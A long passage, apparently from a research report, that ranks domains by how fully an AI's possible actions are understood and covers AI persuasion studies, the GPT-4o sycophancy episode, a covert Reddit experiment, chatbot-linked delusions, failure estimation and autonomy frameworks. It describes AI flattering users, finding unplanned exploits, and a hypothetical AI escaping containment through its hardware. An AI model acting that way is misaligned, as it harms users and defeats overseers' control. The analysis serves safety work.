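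Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not been settled. AI does outperform trained persuaders in text conversations, but the prediction was only that it would not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interest. Giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly counts as that. The closest evidence may be a 2024 experiment on fake emails by Fred Heiding and colleagues, with 101 participants. Messages that an AI had researched and written without human help got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as messages from human experts. This result agrees with the prediction, but the models are now old and the links were harmless. A decisive test would require persuading people to do themselves serious harm, which no ethics board should allow.

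### What short experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to give an AI their attention for about ten minutes and then immediately asked for their opinions. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody has explained why the effects of the conspiracy conversations lasted so much better, at least over two months.

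Repeated conversations might renew the effect or build on it. Datasets such as *Talk2AI* (2026), which follows people through four weeks of conversations on the same topic, should help show whether they do. But participants in such studies still respond one at a time, so the studies will miss cases where a message works mainly because friends discuss it afterwards, as well as cases where friends would have talked someone out of it.

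Experiments of this size can also miss rare harms, as drug trials can. If one of the 3,160 people in the eight-week experiment had been seriously harmed, a question about universal basic income would not have detected it.

### Flattery that nobody planned

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It praised bad ideas, supported people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

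OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company had made several changes that each looked helpful, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

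Bird and Layzell's circuit had become a radio for much the same reason. They rewarded a strong signal and got one from an unexpected source, just as OpenAI rewarded approval and got flattery. Flattery was a recognisable strategy, since people have known for thousands of years that it works, but it reached the public without anyone at OpenAI having chosen it.

Relying on users' ratings would probably favor flattery again. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. Less is known about how flattery combines with deliberate persuasion, according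 to *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studies this in spoken conversations between GPT-4o and 616 people.

The most serious reports concern delusions. During 2025, journalists and psychiatrists described people who, after long conversations with chatbots, became certain that they had made a world-changing discovery or that the chatbot was conscious or divine. Some needed hospital treatment. They described a pattern in which the user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees and adds detail, and the user, now more confident, returns with a bolder version. A reviewer who read any single reply might find little wrong with it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that short tests would not reveal.

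It is hard to say how often chatbots cause such delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or hundreds of thousands of people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but many of them may have been ill already. Still, the case reports make it plausible that chatbots worsen some delusions.

This option was unplanned, but at least one specialist outside the companies that could have tested for it saw the danger early. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. These cases also complicate the debate about self-interest, because some people seem to have acted against their own interests even though no one had instructed an AI to persuade them of anything.

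### The experiment on Reddit users

To avoid the artificial conditions of a survey, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview without telling its users. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments under invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, they first used another model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts.

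The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators informed users in April 2025. The moderators complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

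According to a draft the team shared, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Personalised comments succeeded about 18% of the time and ordinary AI comments about 17%, so personal data again added very little. The team also reported that no user had said they suspected the comments came from an AI.

The draft is weak evidence about how much more persuasive the AI was than the human commenters, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and everyone on the forum had asked for counterarguments. The false identities may also have made the AI's comments more persuasive, since a reader is likely to give extra weight to someone who claims personal experience of the topic.

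Researchers who study persuasion must either ask for consent, which makes people wary, or deceive them. Velez and colleagues found a reasonable compromise. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but not what the chatbot would argue for or when. Testing one topic this way took months and a purpose-built platform.

Better evidence can also make persuasion easier. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected conversations to study persuasive replies, and used the same conversations to train a model to select them. The UK AI Security Institute allowed them to release only 24 example conversations from the later debater experiments, partly because someone could use the full set, with a record of how much each conversation changed the listener's views, to train a more persuasive AI.

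## The five domains compared

Converting the earlier verbal scores, such as "high" and "low to medium", to points makes the domains easier to compare. Very low counts as 0, low as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4, with half points in between. Human involvement is scored in reverse, so a 4 in that column means people hardly affect the result.

Each domain also needs one task to represent it. The easiest tasks would make biology and markets look better understood than they usually are, since a protein design that stays on a computer can't infect anybody and a tiny order barely affects other traders. The table therefore uses the next easiest tasks, which are experiments in a closed laboratory and orders large enough for other traders to notice.

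| Domain and task | Formal rules | Physical closure | Human involvement (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving: submitting a proof to a checker | 4: a program tests every step | 3: the checker runs on ordinary hardware | 4: opinions can't change the verdict |
| Chip design: digital logic | 3: programs check function, timing and layout | 3: margins absorb most stray effects | 3: people write the specification and review the result |
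| Markets: large orders on an exchange | 3: the exchange defines every order and its immediate result | 3: delays and outages seldom matter | 1: other traders react |
| Biology: experiments in a closed laboratory | 1.5: protocols limit the actions but don't determine the results | 2: containment limits where effects can go, but not surprises inside | 2.5: staff can make mistakes or carry something out |
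| Persuasion: freely written messages | 1: laws penalise some messages but don't define the possible ones | 0: persuaded people can do almost anything physical | 0: the result is a change in somebody's mind |

These scores are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could easily differ by a point on one of them. Theorem proving ranks first, chip design second and persuasion last. We place biology and markets together in the middle because their order depends on how we combine the scores.

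### Combining the scores

| Domain | Average | Weakest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 3.67 | 3 |
| Chip design | 3.00 | 3 |
| Markets | 2.33 | 1 |
| Biology | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Persuasion | 0.33 | 0 |

The average puts markets above biology. It lets a good score make up for a bad one, so markets gain 3 points from the exchange's exact rules even though those rules don't make other traders more predictable. Fattore and De Capitani (2025), in *Partially Ordered Sets in Socio-Economic Data Analysis*, call this a compensation effect. They also object to averaging ordinal scores, which give an order but don't show whether the step from low to medium is as big as the step from medium to high. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) adds that sorting things into categories discards a lot of information about how much they differ.

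Giving each criterion equal weight is also a choice. Suppose human involvement gets a weight of *w* and the other two criteria split the rest equally. The averages are then

markets: 3 − 2*w*
biology: 1.75 + 0.75*w*

Biology and markets tie when *w*, the weight on human involvement, is 5/11, or about 45%. A higher weight puts biology ahead, even though the individual scores stay the same.

Ranking domains by their lowest score also puts biology ahead, by 1.5 to 1. This method suits an agent that looks for the easiest way around its limits, because one gap may be enough. Theorem proving and chip design tie at 3 because physical closure is the lowest score for both, which is reasonable given that a proof checker runs on a chip. But the method ignores the other scores, so setting prices and treating patients both get a 1, although price setting scores a point higher on both rules and closure.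 It also assumes that a 1.5 for rules means the same as a 1.5 for human involvement.

A partial order needs neither weights nor a common scale. It ranks one domain above another only if

*a*₁ ≥ *b*₁, *a*₂ ≥ *b*₂ and *a*₃ ≥ *b*₃

where the *a*s are one domain's scores on the three criteria, the *b*s are the other's, and at least one of the scores differs. Rules are compared only with rules, and closure only with closure. Five domains make ten pairs, and this test settles nine of them. Theorem proving ranks above chip design, chip design ranks above both markets and biology, and all four rank above persuasion. Markets and biology remain unordered, because markets do better on rules and closure while biology does better on human involvement.

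Fattore and De Capitani call this kind of result a bucket order, meaning a ranking of groups that leaves the members of each group unordered. They point out that any complete ranking forces incomparable items into some order. A bucket order seems more faithful to the evidence here, which gives no reason to break the tie one way or the other.

Some of the nine settled pairs are less secure than others. Chip design and markets have the same scores for rules and closure, so lowering chip design's score on either by half a point would leave that pair unordered too. Biology is only half a point ahead of persuasion on rules, but persuasion is so far behind on the other two criteria that small changes would still leave it last by both its average score and its lowest score.

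### Tasks within a domain

The choice of task matters even more than the arithmetic. The earlier sections give scores for four settings in biology and four in markets, counting small and large orders separately. The table shows whether the partial order ranks biology or markets higher in each of the 16 combinations.

| | Small orders | Large orders | Price setting | Open-ended dealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
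| Prediction on a computer | Neither | Neither | Biology | Biology |
| Closed laboratory | Neither | Neither | Neither | Biology |
| Use in patients | Markets | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Release into the environment | Markets | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Biology ranks higher than markets in three combinations, markets rank higher in two, and neither ranks higher in the other 11. Asking whether biology is better understood than markets overall therefore makes little sense.

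The differences within biology are also larger than many of those between domains. Prediction on a computer averages 2.67 and release into the environment averages 1.00, a gap of 1.67, while chip design and biology differ by only 1.00 in the main table. Prediction on a computer scores at least as well as analogue circuit design on every criterion, although chip design ranks above biology overall. Whether an AI's designs leave the computer is a better guide to how far it could surprise its supervisors than whether it works in biology.

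### Where the surprises came from

In many of the cases, the surprise came from just outside the part of the domain that people had modelled: the software around Lean's kernel, radio signals in the room with the evolved circuit, other traders' programs in the flash crash, and long conversations with ChatGPT.

The same thing happens outside the five domains. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that a hacker stole $31 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in July 2017. The platform's protocol had been formally verified as cryptographically sound, but the software that implemented it had a flaw.

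*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning system for an underwater vehicle that engineers developed in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant that something had really changed. At sea, noise produces many different readings of the same situation. The system would keep reporting that the world didn't match its model and making new plans, and the vehicle could freeze, drift off course and lose contact with its operators. The engineers solved the problem by grouping similar readings before the planner used them.

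Doctor and colleagues propose measuring a domain's complexity in two parts, one that exists whatever the agent does and one that depends on the agent and its task. This fits the earlier point that weaker and stronger agents face different option spaces in the same domain. But much of what they would measure is the size of the space, such as the number of possible states, and a large space can still be well understood.

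Surprises come from outside the model partly by definition, because people can in principle work out whatever the model covers. But they don't always do so. The pricing programs learned to punish price cuts in a simulation whose rules were all known, and many chips need a new version because of a logic flaw that nobody simulated. The edge of the model is a good first place to look for hidden options, but people still need to search inside the model, even when it is complete.

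### Estimating what nobody has found

Nobody can list the options that people have missed, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how often they will turn up. The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after wartime work with Alan Turing. If *n* is the number of finds so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

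chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here is an example with invented figures. A company collects 200 successful sales messages written by an AI and sorts them by main tactic.

| Tactic | Messages (invented) |
|---|---|
| Price comparison | 80 |
| Customer reviews | 50 |
| Flattery | 30 |
| False deadline | 20 |
| Free sample | 10 |
| Two other tactics, seen twice each | 4 |
| Six other tactics, seen once each | 6 |

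Six tactics appear only once among the 200 messages, so the estimated chance that the next successful message uses a new tactic is 6/200, or 3%. This works because, if we picked one of the messages at random and treated it as the latest to arrive, its tactic would be new to the company only if no other message used it, which is true of six of the 200.

A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates a minimum for the number of kinds still missing. It also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

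*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) = 6² / (2 × 2) = 9

The company has seen 13 tactics and should expect at least nine more, though the unseen ones together would account for only about 3% of messages. Many tactics can therefore remain unseen even when the next message is unlikely to use a new one.

Both answers depend on how the company sorts the messages. If every distinct wording counted as a separate tactic, nearly every tactic would appear only once and the estimate would be close to 100%. If all the messages counted as a single tactic, "sales talk", the estimate would be zero. Sorting is fairly easy for program crashes but much harder for persuasion, where two people could reasonably disagree about whether a message is flattery.

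### Good-Turing in software testing

Marcel Böhme applied these estimates to *fuzzing*, a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on them to see what goes wrong. Fuzzing can reveal faults but can't prove there are none, so testers had no sound way to decide when to stop. Böhme noticed that ecologists have the same problem when they survey rainforest insects, because however many they catch, some species will be missing. In his version, each input is a captured insect, and the path it takes through the tested program's code is its species.

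His main example is libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once:

447 / 63,600,000 ≈ 0.000007

About seven inputs in a million should therefore reveal a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

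The estimate of the number of missing paths was less accurate. At 12 hours, Chao's formula implied a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 5,392, and Böhme's estimate of the total had fallen to 5,408.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents. Their method works like a series of bets that the next test won't reveal a new kind of failure, and a long run of wins is strong evidence that new kinds of failure have become rare. Unlike most ordinary statistical guarantees, theirs remains valid even if a developer checks the result after every test and stops as soon as it is good enough.

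Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents and grouped the failures into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than one further session in ten would show a new kind of failure. A developer would probably want much stronger assurance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a new failure.

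Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh's *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate beyond situations that have never occurred to include those that have occurred too few times for a system to handle reliably, since one earlier example may not be enough to learn from.

### Deliberate search

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future finds come from the same source as past ones, as when a collector keeps sampling insects from one forest. A capable agent may break this assumption because it can choose what to do next.

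Suppose one of the nine missing sales tactics works twice as well as any other. Once the AI discovers this tactic, it may start using it in every message. The company's 3% estimate was correct for the AI's earlier behaviour, but the chance that a message uses a missing tactic would then be 100%.

A milder version of this happens with many modern fuzzers. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and makes small changes to them, so it becomes more likely to find a particular error as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators then substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. The researchers developed new estimators that account for this bias, but they could study how their fuzzer searched,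 which is much harder with an AI that makes its own plans.

The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the 100th input is the first to enter a rarely used section. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the formula gives 1,021/100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability. The formula fails because it counts pieces of code that always run together as separate discoveries. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input had reached. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. On real programs, this method had about a fifth of the usual error.

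Better counting doesn't help with options that the tests can't produce. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, however long it runs. The estimate therefore applies to an attacker with resources similar or inferior to the tester's, and a stronger attacker may find faults that it doesn't cover.

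Testers also can't count a failure they don't recognise. Böhme's example is an attack that gives a user more access rights than they should have. The fuzzer might trigger one by chance, but without a tool for detecting that kind of attack, it would record an ordinary run. Strong uncontainability creates the same difficulty, because testers who don't recognise that a strategy is effective would record it as normal behaviour.

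For Lean, an estimate based on the experience of honest users would have been very low. It would have been accurate for similar users, but unreliable for 2026, when AI systems began searching for faults on purpose. A high estimate is a good reason to continue testing, but a low one is reassuring only if the deployed agent will behave much as it did in the tests.

### "No real domain is closed"

Some people would object to ranking domains at all because every AI runs on physical hardware in the real world, which they would say makes the differences in the table superficial. Arbital's list of ways to win at chess includes forcing a badly designed circuit to act as a radio, using it to reach the Internet, and building a smarter AI there, which then rearranges the universe to look as though the player had won. Arbital also warns that building an agent because you believe you have found a closed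 domain violates the "Omni Test", a test of whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful.

The table already reflects part of this objection, since no domain gets a full score for physical closure. For present systems, the domains still differ in closure, just as an AI that designs circuits in a simulator differs from one that tests them on a workbench.

The objection is much stronger for a superintelligence. Suppose it could get around every physical barrier, so that closure falls to 0 in all five domains. All five would then tie when ranked by their weakest criterion, and biology and markets would tie at 1.33 when ranked by their average. The partial order would not change, but this is little reassurance, because an AI that could escape through its hardware would no longer be bound by the proof checker's rules or cut off from people. The ranking is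 useful for agents whose access to the world people can limit, and less useful as those limits become harder to trust.

### "The scores will soon be out of date"

AI can find new options in a domain and help people close the gaps. It did both for Lean's kernel within a few months, so any score should include a date.

Li and colleagues prove that the chance of meeting an unseen failure cannot rise as testing continues. The proof assumes a fixed system doing tasks of a fixed kind, so the result doesn't apply to a new model.

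The ranking may well last longer than the individual scores, because flaws are much easier to fix in some domains than in others. The Lean team could correct its kernel almost at once. Chip makers can change their next design, but memory already sold stays vulnerable to Rowhammer. An exchange can add a circuit breaker, but traders then adapt to it. Nobody can patch the human mind when an AI discovers a new way to exploit it, although people can learn to recognise a trick once they have heard about it.

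If this is right, progress in AI will tend to widen the gap between the top and the bottom of the ranking. Better simulations of cells could still raise biology's rank. They would help most with questions about a known cell in known conditions, and least with predicting what an organism might do in surroundings nobody has described.

### "A well-understood domain can still be dangerous"

The ranking measures how completely a domain's possible actions are understood, not how dangerous they are. A short method for breaking common encryption could pass every check by a proof checker and still do enormous damage. Knight Capital's losses came from a kind of accident that regulators had already written a rule against. Knowledge can even increase the danger, since a reliable recipe for a poison is more useful to a murderer than an unreliable one.

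A poorly understood domain can also be fairly safe, as Thompson's undamageable chip was. The size of the possible harm therefore needs a separate assessment, which statistics can't supply. Li and colleagues point out that their method treats trivial and catastrophic failures alike. If an event too rare to appear in any feasible test could cause unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can establish an upper limit on the expected harm.

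The ranking helps show which kind of protection is possible. People can write a specific safeguard against a known danger, but they need a general limit, such as a trading cap, to protect against an option nobody has thought of.

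## Using a ranking to decide how much autonomy to permit

A company that deploys an AI has to decide which steps it may take without asking anyone. Even a highly skilled AI may need approval for some steps, just as a bank may require a second signature on an excellent trader's large trades. The ranking helps the company consider how likely the AI is to have options that its supervisors missed. The schemes below for setting autonomy levels don't use such a ranking, but some have room for one. Automated driving shows what happens when regulators tie permission to a written description of a domain.

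### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user's involvement. They treat this as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do. To show the difference, they ask one agent, at each of five levels of autonomy, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has the same model, web browser and coding tools each time, and only the user's role changes.

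| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and calls on the agent for searches and summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when something blocks it or an action needs a signature |
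| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Its option space is small and well understood, so letting it run alone is reasonable. They come close to this point when they discuss the top level of autonomy, which they consider too risky in most cases. One exception they suggest is a closed environment, such as a simulation, that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

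They also propose *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, would run its own tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A developer who later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment would have to apply again.

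Since each certificate names an environment, the outside body could score that environment on the three criteria before choosing a level. Feng and colleagues give no rule for matching levels to environments, and their proposed test doesn't supply one. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the required success rate, evaluators add help from a user, one level at a time, until it passes. The test therefore measures the least help the agent needs to pass. A very persuasive AI would need no help with persuasion tasks, so it would rate as level 5 in persuasion, the domain where unsupervised work is hardest to justify.

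### What an AI can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales instead of one. The framework, published in July 2026, comes from the oil company ExxonMobil. Its capability scale runs from C1, a tool that recognises patterns when somebody calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The permission scale has five levels too:

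| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| A2 | Advise, while people take every action |
| A3 | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse each step, or other safeguards |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| A5 | Run operations under policies that people set beforehand |

A team first rates the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level the team can consider. It then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If not, it moves down a level and asks again. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to go back for redesign.

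One of the company's systems helps engineers review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, so it could technically work at A3, but the company holds it at A2. Nobody can check its findings against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. A second system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is rated more capable, at C4, and is allowed more autonomy, at A3. People can check its output against the source data and reverse its repairs. They still approve important repairs, because a bad one can corrupt other data.

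These decisions depend on whether people can check the output and whether they can undo the action. Both questions are much easier to answer than the three criteria are to apply. Checking is related to formal rules, since an automatic check requires a complete rulebook, and undoing concerns the size of the harm. People could answer both questions and still not discover that the agent has an option nobody listed. Zheng and colleagues report no accident rates or comparisons, so their examples show that a large company can use the method but not that it prevents harm.

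The framework's capability table limits a C1 system to A1, but according to the framework's text, a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a tight scope. The text seems right, as people have let thermostats run unattended for more than a century because thermostats can do so little.

### Delegation envelopes

A single level for a whole system is crude, because most jobs mix harmless steps with risky ones. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, instead decide action by action. They call the set of actions an agent may take without asking its *delegation envelope*:

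*D*ₜ(*K*ₜ) = { *a* ∈ *A*ₜ : *σ*ₜ(*a*) ∧ *ε*ₜ(*a*) ∧ *π*ₜ(*a*) ∧ *ι*ₜ(*a*) }

Here *t* is the time, *A*ₜ is the set of actions available to the agent at that time, and *a* is one of them. *K*ₜ is a written contract in four parts, each of which supplies a test that an action passes or fails. The parts cover the meaning of the task (*σ*), the evidence the agent may use (*ε*), the method (*π*) and the authority to act (*ι*). The sign ∧ means "and", so the envelope contains exactly the actions that pass all four tests.

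In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. Suppose the agent plans to hold a seat that costs 150 more than the original (currency unspecified).

| Test | What the contract requires | The proposed hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* | Arrival before the meeting, in the same cabin | Lands two hours early, same cabin | Pass |
| *ε* | Current travel policy, and seat data under 15 minutes old | Current policy, data 10 minutes old | Pass |
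| *π* | Check the booking and policy first, and be able to release the hold | Both checked, hold can be released | Pass |
| *ι* | Domestic flight, same cabin, at most 200 extra | Domestic, same cabin, 150 extra | Pass |

The agent may place the hold. If the seat data were an hour old, the action would fail *ε*, and the agent would have to fetch new data. If the flight cost 250 extra, the action would fail *ι*, and a person would have to decide. Buying the ticket without approval is outside the envelope, however good the flight is.

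Often the agent can't be sure that an action passes. Armesto and Kolb then require

Pr[*σ*ₜ(*a*) ∧ *ε*ₜ(*a*) ∧ *π*ₜ(*a*) ∧ *ι*ₜ(*a*)] ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*))

where the probability takes account of the contract and everything that has happened so far, *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action, and *α* is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose the agent is 98% sure of each test and the tests are independent. The chance that all four pass is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. That would be enough for a hold with a threshold of 90%, but not for a purchase with a threshold of 99%.

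Armesto and Kolb call a task closed to the extent that people have settled beforehand what makes an action valid. They measure four "closure gaps", each the probability that one part of the contract is still too vague to act on. These gaps differ from the three criteria, which concern whether people know what an action will cause. A charity could close all four gaps by specifying its appeal, the permitted facts, the mailing system and the person in charge, and still have no idea how a particular donor will react. Conversely, "Prove something interesting about prime numbers" is a very vague request, even though it belongs to the best-understood of the five domains.

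The envelope's one advantage with hidden options is that it admits only actions that pass, so an action nobody thought of stays outside by default if the software classifies it correctly. Sequences are harder because actions that are allowed separately may be forbidden together. Many companies, for example, let an employee draft or approve a payment but not do both. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence. But somebody has to know which sequences to forbid, and the pricing programs that punished price cuts used only permitted prices. The paper contains no experiments, and Armesto and Kolb are both executives at a company that develops systems of this kind.

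### Operational design domains for self-driving cars

Automated driving has used written domains for years. An **operational design domain** states the conditions under which engineers designed a vehicle to drive itself, which can include the area, road types, speeds, weather, time of day and features of the traffic. The industry's standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, depends on this domain. A Level 4 car drives itself without human backup but only inside its domain, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

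A company that wants a permit for self-driving cars in California has to describe their operational design domain (the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves) and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering rides to the public. The department can therefore respond to a problem by requiring more supervision or by shrinking the domain.

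The California DMV required more supervision in October 2023, when it suspended two permits held by the robotaxi company Cruise. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* explains that the department can act immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise lost permission to test without a driver and to offer driverless rides, but it could still test the same cars with a safety driver.

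In November 2026 the DMV instead shrank the domain of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, over a problem with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The system had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update meant to correct both faults. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

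The problem returned. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Separately, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rivers counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and, as a remedy for now, is keeping them off freeways.

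Waymo's engineers already knew about roadworks. A list of freeway conditions would certainly have included them, and the June update dealt with them specifically, but the engineers misjudged how the car would behave when it met them. The limits of a domain described in words can also be hard to apply in practice. For example, a rule that excludes closed lanes works only if the car can tell that a lane is closed.

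A good average record didn't reveal the problem either. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so problems there may barely affect that figure.

Waymo's response to flooding worked better than its prediction of it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on into it. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads that might flood. It could do this because it owns every car and controls where each one may go. The developer of an AI model that anyone can download has no such control over the copies.

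### The EU sorts AI by possible harm

The EU's AI Act, the most extensive law on the subject, classifies systems first by what they are for. It bans a few uses, such as manipulation that causes significant harm. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and safety parts in regulated products. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Most remaining systems are subject to few duties under the Act.

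These classes don't follow the ranking. A credit-scoring program that can output only a number between 0 and 1,000 is high-risk, because the number can determine whether somebody gets a home. A shop's sales chatbot can write anything to a customer, but it usually falls into the disclosure class. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) applies the law to an imaginary banking assistant that explains bills and arranges payments. The assistant's intended purpose determines its class, so the bank keeps credit decisions out of its scope. According to the paper, a banking assistant isn't automatically high-risk.

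Some parts of the Act do relate to how well a domain is understood. It defines risk as a combination of the severity of harm and its probability, and people can estimate probabilities better in a domain they understand. Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt from that classification if they perform only a narrow procedural task. Makers of high-risk systems must analyse "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. Hidden options are by definition hard to foresee, but makers must also consider risks found by monitoring systems in use.

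Sorting by harm is sensible for a law that exists to protect people, and a regulator can list uses more easily than it can score how completely their possible actions are understood. But sorting by harm does little to help a company choose between a spending cap, a human reviewer and a sealed laboratory.

The Act applies in stages:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans |
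| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to postpone them.

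### Understanding and stakes together

A company needs both measures, so the grid below combines them. It shows one task from each of the five domains, and the placements are judgements based on the earlier evidence.

| | Worst harm small or capped | Worst harm large or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Theorem proving: submitting proofs to a checker on an isolated machine | Chip design: sending a finished digital layout to the factory |
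| Partly understood | Markets: executing orders under an enforced position limit | Biology: building AI-written viruses in a closed laboratory |
| Poorly understood | None of the five | Persuasion: writing freely to a charity's donors |

The theorem prover can work at Feng and colleagues' top level, where the user is an observer, as long as a person reads the statement it proves. The chip designer can do nearly everything alone, but a person should approve the manufacturing order, because mistakes are expensive to fix once the masks are made. The trading agent can act without approval while software enforces its limit. That limit protects only the firm, so an order big enough to disturb the whole market would belong in the right-hand column.

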